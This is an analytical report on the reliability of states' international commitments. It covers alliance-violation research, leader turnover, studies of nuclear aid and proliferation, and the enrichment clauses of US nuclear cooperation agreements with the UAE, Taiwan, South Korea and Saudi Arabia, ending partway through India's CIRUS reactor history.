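Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) studied alliances between pairs of states from 1919 onwards. They distinguished new leaders who depend on the same groups in society as their predecessors from new leaders who answer to different groups. As Kimball and Alatassi summarise the results, a change to a leader who answers to different groups made alliance violations nearly four times as likely in non-democracies. It had no observable effect in democracies, even when another party took power.

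In a dictatorship, the state's interests may depend heavily on whose support the leader needs, which qualifies the idea that interests matter and leaders don't. The weak point is the measurement, because researchers often have little evidence for judging which groups a dictator depends on.

The good record of democracies also has more than one possible explanation. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015), in *Careful Commitments*, examined alliances signed between 1815 and 2003 and found that democracies promise each other less. They more often agree only to consult, and their defence pacts more often list the conditions under which they must fight. The United States, for example, limited its obligations under the 1954 Southeast Asia treaty to cases of communist aggression, so the treaty did not require it to help Pakistan in a war against India. Leaders who expect voters to punish a broken promise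 have reason to make only promises they can keep. The states most likely to be bound by an agreement are thus the most careful about what they sign, which makes it still harder to tell whether treaties constrain states or are signed mainly by states that would have complied anyway.

Other researchers dispute that democracies are more reliable. Gartzke and Gleditsch argued in 2004 that regular turnover of leaders makes democracies less reliable allies. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, attribute reliability to a state's geopolitical situation and its opportunities to break its commitments, not to its domestic institutions.

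Leaders seem to matter more when a country is already spending money and losing lives to keep its promise. *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001* (Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago, 2015) covers 43 joint military interventions. Excluding the state that led each one leaves 143 troop contributions by 62 countries. In 19 of these, the country breached its commitment by withdrawing before the leading state ended the operation, or by changing its troops' mission without that state's agreement. In 33 of the 143 cases, the contributing country changed its leader during the operation.

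A change of leader raised the chance of early withdrawal by about 10 percentage points on average. When each country that had changed its leader was matched with a similar one that had not, the estimated effect grew to between 11 and 28 points, depending on which other factors were included. In the version that accounts for regime type and elections, a new leader roughly doubled the risk everywhere. For a democracy with no election during the operation, the risk rose from 0.8 to 1.6 percent. For a non-democracy with no election, it rose from 5.9 to 13.1 percent.

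Democracies that held an election during the operation were also about three times as likely to withdraw early as those that did not. Tago's earlier study of the American-led coalition in Iraq similarly found that countries tended to leave in election months, but that a change of leader alone made no clear difference.

These estimates rest on only 19 withdrawals, and the fullest version of the model uses 14 variables to explain them, so a handful of cases could change the results considerably. A failing war may also both bring down a government and prompt a withdrawal, in which case the war, not the new leader, explains the withdrawal. Only two democracies in the data changed their ruling coalition and then withdrew early, too few to test whether the new leader's politics mattered.

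Their comparison of Australia and South Korea in the Vietnam War shows both the argument and its limits. Four Australian prime ministers from the same party held office during the war. The first two believed in fighting communism abroad, before it could reach Australia. The third, John Gorton, preferred to defend the country from home and announced a gradual withdrawal in December 1969. South Korea kept the same leader, Park Chung-hee, and left its remaining 37,000 troops in Vietnam until the United States ceased operations in March 1973. But South Korea earned far more from American payments than Australia did, and the United States had begun to withdraw its own troops by December 1969.

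These findings need not contradict those of Leeds, Mattes and Vogel. An alliance usually requires little until a war comes, so a new leader can easily keep it. Troops abroad are a continuing burden, and a new leader can bring them home without admitting a mistake. A promise that regularly costs the recipient money or hurts its pride is probably more vulnerable to a change of leader than one it can keep by doing nothing.

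### Do violators pay for it later?

A state that breaks a promise and then can't find new partners suffers a heavy loss, which would add to the penalty S in the compliance rule. Kimball and Alatassi tested whether violators have trouble finding new partners, using 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950. Of the 18 states that had been responsible for a violation, 17 (94 percent) formed new alliances after 1949, compared with 31 of the other 42 (74 percent).

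This comparison is crude because it gives each state one label for more than a century of conduct, and because some of the violators were probably great powers that others wanted as allies whatever they had done. Gibler's 2008 study of pairs of states reached the opposite conclusion, that leaders who have violated an alliance are less likely to form new ones while in office.

Both findings could be right if foreign governments punish leaders rather than countries, as in the leadership turnover model described earlier. McGillivray and Stam's research on economic sanctions offers some support. They found that a change of leader affects how long sanctions last, but only in non-democracies. If governments do punish leaders, the threat of punishment would deter a leader who expects to stay in power for decades more than one who expects to leave soon.

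### From alliances to conditions of supply

We can learn little about supply conditions from the overall rates of 50, 67 or 75 percent, because an ally must do something dangerous on a rare occasion, whereas a recipient must refrain from something every day for decades. An alliance also has no equivalent of a final delivery, so none of these studies can test the prediction that recipients ask for better terms once their supplies have arrived.

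The effects of particular circumstances on alliances may carry over to supply agreements, which usually join a strong state to a weaker one and often involve trade, investment or security. Alliances with these features were violated less often. But Kimball and Alatassi also note that when a major and a minor power are allied, the major power is more likely to break its word in wartime, while the minor power tends to keep its own. By analogy, a small state that depends on American chips may have more reason to doubt Washington's assurances than Washington has to doubt the small state's.

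In a state that is not a democracy, the greater danger to a promise is a new ruler who depends on different people from the last one. The Emirati succession of 2022 kept power in one family, so the alliance evidence gives no reason to expect a broken promise. On the supplier's side, a treaty with South Korea or the UAE resembles an alliance, and a change of governing party might not disturb it much. An export licensing policy has no treaty behind it and is probably more like a troop contribution, which a new government can reconsider at once.

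### Civil nuclear aid and weapons programmes

The closest statistical evidence on the effects of supplying technology comes from nuclear power. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of states signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that states that had received civil nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme or build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

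Fuhrmann's data include both states that built a bomb entirely with their own equipment and states that misused a supplied reactor. Only the latter broke a condition of supply, so the data do not measure broken promises. He argues that civil aid tempts states to seek weapons because it gives them trained people and working facilities, which make a later weapons programme cheaper and more likely to succeed. In the compliance rule, this means the supplier's own deliveries raise g.

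Christoph Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor challenged this argument in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010), an exchange in *International Security*, and Fuhrmann defended his conclusions in a reply. There are good reasons for caution about the correlation. Most states that have received civil aid have never sought a bomb. A state that already wants one has a motive to sign civil agreements, so its interest in a bomb may come before the aid. Signed agreements are also an imperfect measure of aid, since some led to large projects and others to very little.

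The kind of help a supplier gives also matters. Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that sensitive aid, meaning help with bomb design or with making weapons-grade material, strongly increased a state's chances of acquiring nuclear weapons. This supports focusing suppliers' conditions on enrichment and reprocessing, but Fuhrmann's finding suggests that such conditions leave part of the risk in place.

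Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, offered a reason so few recipients go further. A nuclear power programme makes a bomb technically easier, but it also draws foreign attention and gives the state more to lose from sanctions. Aid therefore raises g, but it can also raise p and S. Miller found that states with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Miller studied power programmes and Fuhrmann studied cooperation agreements, so their results do not directly contradict each other. The results suggest that a supplier gains more by staying involved in a recipient's programme than by delivering equipment and leaving.

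### Does the NPT restrain its members?

*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that only North Korea has ever withdrawn from the NPT. No country has made nuclear weapons while the treaty and its safeguards applied to it. As with other treaties, this strong record may only reflect which states chose to join.

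Researchers who tried to measure the NPT's effect on nuclear proliferation have reached varying results. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that Fuhrmann and Lupu summarized 13 quantitative studies.

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) addressed the problem that states that join treaties may already differ from those that don't. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated each government's general willingness to commit to treaties and accounted for it when comparing NPT members with non-members. States that had ratified the NPT were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This is better evidence that the treaty constrains states than a simple count of compliant members. They suggest that the treaty works partly by revealing information about other states' behaviour, which makes the consequences of cheating worse, and partly through domestic politics.

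The adjustment is limited by the measure it uses, because a government's general attitude to treaties may not reflect whether it wants nuclear weapons. If wanting them affects both whether a state joins the treaty and whether it starts a weapons programme, that desire may explain some of the treaty's apparent effect. The study also depends on researchers knowing which states had weapons programmes, and members have more reason than non-members to conceal theirs.

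### Former rebels and threatened sanctions

Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2015), in *When Leaders Matter*, studied national leaders from 1945 to 2000 and found that those who had taken part in a rebellion were more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons. They argued that former rebels place a high value on national independence. Revolutions often bring such leaders to power, but succession within an established ruling family or party seldom does.

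This is indirect evidence about promises, because the study counted weapons programmes whether or not the state had promised to avoid them. Former rebels also tend to govern countries with recent wars and hostile neighbours, which could explain part of their interest in a bomb even after statistical adjustment. A supplier can conclude at most that a state's promise needs closer attention when a revolutionary comes to power than after a routine succession.

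In an earlier study, *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argued that the threat of American sanctions deters the states that would suffer most from them, and that this success is hidden because those states never start a nuclear weapons programme. Sanctions have rarely stopped a programme that was already under way. Since the late 1970s, when Congress wrote such penalties into law and Washington began to use them regularly, the states that have gone ahead have mostly been isolated ones with little to lose.

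The record of imposed sanctions can mislead because it leaves out the states that the threat of sanctions deterred. Suppose twenty states consider building nuclear weapons. Fifteen depend on American trade or protection and drop the idea because they expect sanctions. The other five go ahead, the United States imposes sanctions on them, and none of them stops. Sanctions have then failed every time they were imposed, although the threat of them worked in fifteen of the twenty cases.

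Miller tested the argument on data from 1950 to 2000 and studied South Korea and Taiwan in detail. States that depended more on the United States were less likely to begin nuclear weapons programmes after the threat of sanctions became credible. Congress's role also fits Schelling's point that a government can strengthen a threat by giving up some of its freedom to back down. This effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe a programme that a state decided not to start. Over the same years, more states joined the NPT and supplier governments tightened their export controls, so these pressures may account for effects attributed to sanctions.

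If Miller is right, suppliers should judge a threat by how many dependent states keep their promises, rather than by what happens to the few that break them.

All of this nuclear research relies on very few events, because only about twenty states have ever seriously pursued nuclear weapons, depending on the definition of pursuit. Researchers enlarge the sample by counting each country in each year as a separate observation, which adds thousands of rows but no weapons programmes. Dating the start of one programme a few years earlier or later, or deciding that a state was only exploring the idea, can change whether the programme began before or after the state received aid, joined the NPT or came under threat of sanctions. The studies also reuse the same programmes, so papers that agree do not independently confirm one another.

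## What no-enrichment clauses say and how they have been rewritten

Research on alliances suggests that the form of a promise affects how it ends. Alliances with fixed terms were renegotiated more often, and those approved by a legislature less often. Too few states have made promises about enrichment for a similar study, but most of the agreements are public and can be read as contracts. They differ a good deal in what the recipient would lose by breaching them and in how easily the parties can change the terms.

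### The nine conditions in American law

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act lists nine conditions that an agreement must contain if the recipient has no nuclear weapons. The summaries by Kerr and Nikitin and the Arms Control Association come to this:

| Condition | What the recipient accepts | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lasting safeguards | Inspection of supplied items never lapses | Supplied items |
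| 2. Full safeguards | The IAEA inspects all its peaceful nuclear activities | The whole country |
| 3. Peaceful use | No explosive or military use | Supplied items |
| 4. Right of return | The United States may take items back after a nuclear test or the end of IAEA safeguards | Supplied items, and plutonium or enriched uranium made with them |
| 5. No transfer | No passing on without American consent | Supplied material and classified data |
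| 6. Physical security | Adequate protection against theft and sabotage | Supplied material |
| 7. Enrichment and reprocessing | Neither without American approval | Supplied material and material made with supplied items |
| 8. Storage | American approval of storage | Supplied plutonium and highly enriched uranium |
| 9. Sensitive technology | All the conditions above apply to whatever it is used to build | Facilities and material derived from that technology |

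Only the full safeguards reach the whole country, and they provide for inspection without limiting what a state may build.

A state that openly builds an enrichment plant and lets inspectors in doesn't trigger the right of return, because it has neither tested a bomb nor ended its safeguards. Even when the right applies, fresh fuel can be shipped back, but a power reactor that has run for years is radioactive and built into its site. In practice, the right matters mostly for fuel and spare parts, and as a legal basis for ending supply.

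The President may exempt an agreement from any of the nine conditions by finding that the condition would seriously harm American nonproliferation aims or endanger national security. An exempted agreement cannot take effect unless Congress votes for it. An agreement that meets all nine conditions may take effect without a vote after 90 days of "continuous session", unless Congress has passed a law to stop it. Weekends and short breaks count towards the 90 days, but the count restarts if Congress adjourns without setting a date to return.

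### When exports must stop, and who can let them continue

Section 129 of the same law lists the conduct that requires the United States to end nuclear exports to a country. Exports to a state without nuclear weapons must end if it tests a nuclear device, ends or materially violates IAEA safeguards, or does work of "direct significance" for making a bomb and has not done enough to stop that work. Conduct that ends exports to any country includes materially violating its agreement with the United States, helping a state without nuclear weapons to acquire them, and selling such a state reprocessing technology outside an international arrangement that Washington supports.

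None of these triggers takes effect until the President determines that the event took place. He can still waive the cut-off by finding that it would seriously harm nonproliferation aims or "otherwise jeopardize the common defense and security". The waiver goes to Congress for 60 days of continuous session and stands unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it. The President can veto that resolution, so opponents may need two-thirds of both houses.

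Congress therefore has more control over approving an unusual agreement than over stopping unusual leniency later. A President needs a vote of Congress to drop one of the nine conditions, but he can overlook a breach unless Congress votes against him by a very large margin. For some related waivers, the law originally let Congress overrule the President by a concurrent resolution, which he cannot veto. But Kerr and Nikitin note that this method has been open to legal challenge since the Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha*. In the compliance rule, the chance that the United States punishes a detected breach (q) therefore depends mostly on the President, who changes at least every eight years.

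### The Emirati ban

The Bush administration signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with the UAE in January 2009, just before it left office, but never sent it to Congress, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., UAE Sign New Nuclear Cooperation Pact* (2009). The Obama administration signed a revised version that May. In papers published with the White House's *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Energy Secretary Steven Chu told Obama that the two governments had reopened the text mainly to add an explicit ban on enrichment and reprocessing. Here a change of government in the supplier state produced a stricter promise. The change was easy to make then because the United States had delivered nothing yet and the UAE had already adopted the policy on its own.

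Article 7 bars the UAE from possessing "sensitive nuclear facilities" or carrying out enrichment or reprocessing on its territory. The definition of those facilities also covers plants that produce heavy water or make fuel containing plutonium. Unlike the nine standard conditions, the ban applies regardless of where the equipment or uranium came from. Because the ban covers only UAE territory, Article 7 would not stop an Emirati company from buying a share in an enrichment plant abroad.

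If the UAE materially violates the ban, Article 13 allows but does not require the United States to stop cooperating, demand its items back and terminate the agreement on 90 days' written notice. Before acting, the United States must consider whether the violation was deliberate and, if it was not, try to give the UAE time to correct it. It must also pay fair market value for whatever it takes back, so the UAE's main loss would be working reactors and future supply rather than money.

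Either side can use Article 13 against the other, but only for breaches of certain articles. The UAE gave up the means to make its own fuel in return for a commitment that the United States "shall endeavor" to ensure a reliable supply, and a breach of that commitment would not let the UAE use Article 13. The written penalties therefore protect the supplier against a breach much better than they protect the recipient against an unreliable supplier.

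Several other provisions deal with a crisis:

- If the IAEA stops applying safeguards for any reason, the two governments must arrange a replacement. The United States then gains the right to review facility designs, require records and send inspectors, whom the UAE may not unreasonably refuse.
- In exceptional circumstances, the United States may require the UAE to send plutonium or enriched uranium covered by the agreement to the United States or a third country.
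- The United States could not license any exports until the UAE had an Additional Protocol in force. The UAE met this condition in December 2010, a year after the agreement took effect.

The agreement runs for 30 years, to December 2039, and neither side may leave early unless the other commits a serious breach. Under Article 17, the ban continues after that date for as long as any supplied material, equipment or component covered by the agreement remains in the country, unless both governments agree that it is no longer usable for any relevant nuclear activity. If American parts are still inside Emirati reactors in the 2050s, the ban will probably still apply.

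### What the UAE can claim if a neighbour gets better terms

In an agreed minute that is legally part of the agreement, the United States confirms that the UAE's terms shall be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it gives any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons in a peaceful nuclear cooperation agreement. The drafters modelled this provision on the 1981 American agreement with Egypt.

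If another state gets better terms, the UAE may ask for full details of them, and then for consultations about "the possibility of amending" its own agreement to restore equal treatment. Article 14 allows amendments only if both sides agree, so the UAE would have a strong argument for one but no automatic release from the ban. Nour Eid's description in DW of a right to renegotiate is accurate if it means a right to open talks. If Saudi Arabia started enriching and the UAE followed without an amendment, the UAE would be breaching Article 7, although it could reply that Washington had broken its word first. No court would decide between them, because the agreement leaves disputes to negotiation or another peaceful method that both accept.

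The minute requires the United States to share another state's terms only as far as U.S. law and U.S. agreements with that state permit, and part of the Saudi deal is in confidential letters. The minute also covers only terms that the United States grants in a peaceful nuclear cooperation agreement. The 2015 Iran deal limited Iranian enrichment but was not such an agreement, which is probably why the UAE had little legal basis for a complaint, though it could object politically.

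As of early December 2026, the UAE does not appear to have asked for new terms. The Saudi agreement is not in force, so Abu Dhabi may be waiting to see what terms Riyadh gets. The UAE also relies on American goodwill for its AI chips, which may make this a bad time to press for changes, though that is a guess. Article 14 would let it request a review at any time.

### Taiwan, Vietnam and South Korea

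The Obama administration presented the Emirati agreement as a model for the region but did not insist on it elsewhere. In December 2013, after an interdepartmental review, it announced that it would not require every partner to give up enrichment and reprocessing. Its next three agreements with states without nuclear weapons ranged from strict to permissive.

Taiwan, which had worked towards a bomb in earlier decades, accepted a binding ban on enrichment in an agreement that took effect in June 2014 and has no end date. Taiwan depends on the United States for its security, so the penalty for breaking the promise would go far beyond losing nuclear fuel. Kerr and Nikitin describe the Emirati ban as one that other American agreements lack, which was true in 2009 but seems to overlook Taiwan's agreement.

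Vietnam's agreement, in force since October 2014, does not ban enrichment. Its preamble records that Vietnam intends to rely on international markets for fuel instead of acquiring sensitive technology, but a preamble normally creates no obligations of its own. If a later Vietnamese government built an enrichment plant with its own resources, the United States could complain of a broken political commitment but would struggle to show a material violation of the agreement.

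South Korea's 2015 agreement leaves the decision on enrichment to a joint commission, rather than banning or allowing it outright. Since Washington dropped its objection in November 2025, the two governments have been negotiating the scope of an enrichment programme that would not involve American technology, the Arms Control Association reports. This did not require amending the agreement, because the restraint had depended on the American government continuing to refuse.

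Congress also has less say over this kind of consent. Approval for a partner to enrich or reprocess American-supplied material is usually a "subsequent arrangement" under Section 131 of the Act. Such an arrangement can take effect as little as 15 days after the Energy Secretary publishes a finding that it will not harm American security, though reprocessing involves a report to Congress and a somewhat longer wait.

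Such consent can become routine, as it did for Japan. In 1978 the United States approved one Japanese request to send spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing, the first "subsequent arrangement" under the law. More approvals followed one at a time. In 1988 a revised agreement gave Japan advance consent for 30 years, and Congress did not block it. Advance consent suits a recipient that has to plan power stations decades ahead, but the supplier gives up its regular opportunities to reconsider.

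| Recipient | In force | Restraint on enrichment | Who can relax it | State of the promise, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | December 2009 | Binding ban on its territory | Both governments, by amending the agreement | Kept |
| Taiwan | June 2014 | Binding ban | Both sides, by amending the agreement | Kept |
| Vietnam | October 2014 | Statement of intent in the preamble | Vietnam, by changing its policy | Kept, with little to test it |
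| South Korea | November 2015 | Joint commission must agree; below 20 percent | The US government, by consenting | Renegotiated in 2015; scope now under discussion |
| Saudi Arabia | Not yet | Written agreement after a joint study; 5 percent, possibly 20 | The US government, by consenting | Signed but not in force |

### What the Saudi agreement allows

In an earlier memorandum published by the U.S. Department of Energy, Saudi Arabia, like the UAE, affirmed its intent to rely on existing fuel markets "as an alternative to the pursuit of enrichment and reprocessing". The UAE put almost identical words into Article 7, but Saudi Arabia never made its promise binding. In 2023 the Saudi energy minister announced plans for the "entire nuclear fuel cycle", including low-enriched uranium for export. This fits the expectation that governments drop informal promises with little formal process, although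 the same royal house stayed in power throughout.

Talks on a full agreement lasted more than a decade. They stalled because Saudi Arabia would accept neither a ban on enrichment and reprocessing nor the Additional Protocol, and they succeeded only when the Trump administration dropped both demands. Marco Rubio's role suggests that an office can shape a position more than a person's record does. He had written a bill as a senator, with the Democrat Edward Markey, that would have made both demands compulsory for any Saudi deal, but as Secretary of State he co-signed the memorandum to the President that accompanied a deal that included neither.

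The administration also faced Section 1264 of the defence authorisation act for the 2020 fiscal year, which bars the President from sending Congress the required proliferation assessment for an agreement with a state that has no Additional Protocol in force. The section lifts the bar 90 days after the President submits a report explaining how the agreement would serve American security. The administration submitted one in November 2025 for the partner that had resisted the Additional Protocol requirement longest.

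US Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed the US-Saudi nuclear agreement on 20 July 2026, and the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed it on 22 July. It will reportedly last thirty years, according to the Atlantic Council's *What to know about the new US-Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). Uranium covered by the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing" after a two-year joint study, which is to begin when the agreement takes effect. The study will look for suitable enrichment options, including technology that might first need further development in the United States, and consider proliferation risks and whether the IAEA could inspect effectively. The two governments would then discuss whether to transfer plants or technology.

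Any plant using American technology could enrich uranium to 5 percent, the level of ordinary reactor fuel. Enriching to 20 percent would require the parties to complete a further study of that level. Most of the enrichment effort comes early, so the higher limit is a much larger concession than it looks.

Read strictly, the text does not commit the United States to anything on enrichment, because each stage still requires written American consent. Saudi Arabia gains an agreed route to enrichment and, according to press reports, a fallback. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that if the study does not support enrichment, Saudi Arabia may pursue it alone or with another foreign partner after ten years. If so, the deal contains something like a ten-year no-enrichment promise. That is stricter than the nine conditions,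 which leave a recipient free to enrich its own uranium at once, but much weaker than the Emirati ban. The fallback would also give Riyadh little reason to mind if the study came out against enrichment.

One option under discussion is a "black box", a plant that Americans would build and run so that Saudi staff never handled the centrifuges. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a state without nuclear weapons, in a black box or otherwise. American control would make secret misuse difficult. It would offer less protection if relations broke down, when Saudi Arabia could seize the plant, or in a war, when somebody would have to defend it. Information could also leak through the joint study, Saudi regulators, or the declarations Saudi Arabia must make to the IAEA.

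### Inspection only where the Americans are

Saudi Arabia signed a bilateral safeguards agreement with the United States instead of an Additional Protocol. The text that the Arms Control Association reviewed assigns inspections to the IAEA, although DW described the deal as excluding the agency. The IAEA's Board of Governors must approve the arrangement before joint work begins. The arrangement's weakness is that it limits where inspectors may go.

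| | Additional Protocol | US–Saudi bilateral safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Places covered | Sites across the country, including some without nuclear material | "Covered sites", where US–Saudi cooperation takes place |
| Undeclared sites | Inspectors can request access | No clear right; the two governments consult the IAEA |
| Uranium mines and mills | Covered | Apparently not, if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
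| Centrifuge research without uranium | Covered | Not covered |
| Environmental sampling | At particular places and over wide areas | At particular places only |
| Short-notice visits | Yes | Yes, with 24 hours' notice, or two if inspectors are already on site |

Saudi Arabia must also give the IAEA a list of covered sites, a ten-year plan for its fuel-cycle work and yearly updates. These measures would give inspectors a good chance of noticing if someone diverted uranium from an American-built plant. They would help much less in finding a second plant elsewhere, and centrifuges are easy to hide because they fit into small or buried buildings.

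The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with the nonbinding guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 states that coordinate their nuclear export policies. In 2011 the group agreed, at American urging, that members should supply enrichment technology only to states that have an Additional Protocol or, until they have one, appropriate safeguards agreed with the IAEA, such as a regional inspection system. The Trump administration could argue that its bilateral arrangement meets the interim condition, but the guidelines treat such arrangements as a step toward a Protocol, which Saudi Arabia has refused.

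Members of Congress can read the two confidential side letters, but the public cannot. Reports suggest that the letters contain some of the most important terms, perhaps including the black box and the ten-year wait. The Arms Control Association urged senators to reject the deal in a November 2026 brief, which refers to reporting that one letter lets Saudi Arabia choose foreign companies if they offer better terms than American ones.

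### A condition added after signature

On 23 July, the day after the announcement, Trump posted that the deal was "totally subject to Saudi Arabia joining" the Abraham Accords, under which the UAE, Bahrain and other states have recognised Israel. He also wrote that "there will be no enrichment of material", according to *Trump Throws Cold Water on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) from FDD, a Washington research institute. Neither condition is in the text his Energy Secretary had just signed. By 23 July, members of both parties had begun to criticise the agreement, and Fortune (2026) reported that conservative commentators were asking why Saudi Arabia should get such terms without giving anything in return.

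The White House sent the unchanged agreement to Congress on 24 August. An official told Reuters that Trump still insisted it would take effect only if Saudi Arabia normalised relations with Israel (*Trump sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress*, 2026). Saudi Arabia says it will join the Abraham Accords only once an independent Palestinian state exists, according to bne IntelliNews' *Trump says Saudi nuclear deal bars enrichment, ties it to Abraham Accords*.

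Trump may be able to enforce his demand without changing the agreement's text. Once congressional review ends, an agreement can take effect, but the President does not have to complete it. The Emirati agreement came into force only when the two governments exchanged diplomatic notes. If the Saudi one works the same way, Washington can hold back its note. Washington added two conditions within a day of the announcement, which gives Riyadh early evidence that its supplier might drop or add others later.

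Congress could have stopped the agreement itself. Senators Merkley and Markey introduced a resolution of disapproval on 15 October (Senator Jeff Merkley's office, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). On 1 December they told reporters that they expected a Senate vote late that week or early the next (Zengerle, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Vote on Trump's Saudi nuclear deal expected before December 13* gave the latest expected date. The result was still open in the first days of December, but Zengerle reported that the resolution was unlikely to win majorities in both houses, and Trump could veto it if it did.

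Some Republicans have reservations about the Saudi deal but may not vote against it. Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, asked in November 2025 for the full "gold standard" in any Saudi deal. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana was uncomfortable with the agreement but told CBS, "I don't think it's going to happen, anyway." A senator who expects the deal to fail over the Abraham Accords demand has little reason to defy the President. Congress could also attach conditions to exports by ordinary legislation, as it did for China in 1985.

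### Do strict clauses send buyers to Russia or China?

The administration's public case for the Saudi terms is largely commercial. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promised exports, jobs and a partnership lasting decades, and said the deal upholds the highest nonproliferation standards. Supporters also argue on security grounds that a buyer Washington turns away will go to Russia or China, which will impose fewer conditions, and that the United States would then lose its consent rights as well as the sale. The earlier finding that a supplier gains more by staying involved in a recipient's programme gives this argument some weight.

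The argument that American refusal would only change the supplier is persuasive for reactors. Saudi Arabia has asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for its first two, so it does not need an American one. The argument is weaker for enrichment. During more than ten years of American refusal, neither Russia nor China supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, although both already had nuclear cooperation arrangements with it. The Arms Control Association suggests a commercial reason. Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, likes to sell fuel for the whole life of a reactor, and a customer that can make its own fuel is worth less. The Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines may also have discouraged a sale, and an American exception would weaken them. This is only one case, and China could still offer enrichment technology, since it has already helped Saudi Arabia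 explore for uranium.

There is better evidence that few states will permanently give up enrichment. Since its agreement with the United Arab Emirates, the United States has brought agreements, including renewals, into force with nine partners that have no nuclear weapons: Australia, Vietnam, Taiwan, South Korea, Norway, Mexico, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand. Only Taiwan accepted a binding ban. Some of the others might have agreed if Washington had pressed harder, and several probably have no wish to enrich. Still, a supplier that demanded the ban from everyone would probably have signed fewer agreements, and it would have lost the other nine conditions with each partner that refused.

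Lenient enrichment terms for one country make it harder to restrict others. Iran has long objected to restrictions that other states without nuclear weapons do not face, and Trump wants it to suspend enrichment for 15 to 20 years. That will be harder to obtain if Saudi Arabia, its rival across the Gulf, could have an enrichment plant after a two-year study. The National makes a similar point but adds that demanding no enrichment would sink the Saudi deal, so either choice now harms a US goal. Henry Sokolski of the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center has asked what precedent the deal sets for Turkey, Egypt and the UAE.

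The "gold standard" combines an enrichment ban with the Additional Protocol. Few partners have accepted the ban, but almost all have a protocol in force. Of the 25 partners that Kerr and Nikitin list with active agreements, only Argentina and Brazil lack one, and those two have a joint system for checking each other's nuclear material. Asking for the protocol has not generally driven buyers away. A state with nothing to hide gives up little by accepting it, so a refusal is informative. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration's unclassified assessment does not adequately explain Saudi Arabia's refusal. Alexander Bollfrass of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, quoted in the Altoona Mirror (2026), called the decision not to require the best available safeguards "a revolutionary new approach" to nonproliferation.

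On this evidence, the United States had a reasonable case for giving way on permanent renunciation but a weak one for giving way on inspection. Riyadh might have rejected the deal over the Protocol alone. The United States would then have lost a reactor order that American companies may not win even now, since their reactors are likely to cost more and take longer to build than Russian or South Korean ones. Supporters of the 2008 agreement with India also promised reactor sales, and no American company has sold India a reactor since.

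## Nuclear technology supplied for peaceful use, and what recipients did with it

Much of the detail in American nuclear agreements exists because an earlier, vaguer promise failed. When India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, its suppliers had little more to rely on than the words "peaceful purposes". Congress responded in 1978 by requiring that all of a recipient's nuclear facilities be open to inspection and that exports stop after any nuclear test.

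In the 1970s Iran, Taiwan and South Korea were also building nuclear industries with foreign help, and leaders in all three kept open the possibility of a bomb. American pressure ended the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programmes, but it did not stop India from testing or Iran from enriching uranium in secret.

### India and the meaning of "peaceful"

In April 1956 Canada agreed to provide India with a research reactor under the Colombo Plan, an aid programme for Asia. According to Nonproarchive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada would pay for the design and manufacture, and India would supply the site and local labour and use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster* puts the cost at about $17 million, of which Canada gave $9.5 million as aid.

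The CIRUS reactor started up in July 1960. It needed heavy water, which slows neutrons while absorbing few of them and so lets unenriched uranium sustain a chain reaction. The United States sold India 21 tons of heavy water, also for peaceful purposes. Reactors of this type produce plutonium very efficiently.

Outsiders had little means of checking what India did with the plutonium. A US memorandum held by the National Security Archive, a Washington research group, describes the terms of Canada's letter about fuel for the CIRUS reactor. India's Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records and inspect itself, though Canada could ask for a joint audit. The American heavy water came with a guarantee but no inspections.

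In 1968 Canadian experts discovered that India had irradiated some reactor fuel only lightly, which yields plutonium suited to weapons. They told American diplomats that India could make up to 12 kilograms of plutonium a year, according to Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*. Indian officials openly said that the agreements let them use the plutonium for any peaceful purpose, including explosions to dig canals and reservoirs.

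The suppliers replied that the technology of a nuclear explosive for digging canals is indistinguishable from that of a bomb. In November 1970 the United States told India this in a formal note that named CIRUS. In October 1971 Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau warned Indira Gandhi that using plutonium from Canadian-supplied reactors in an explosive would force Canada to reassess its nuclear cooperation. Gandhi called the concern "hypothetical", according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group.

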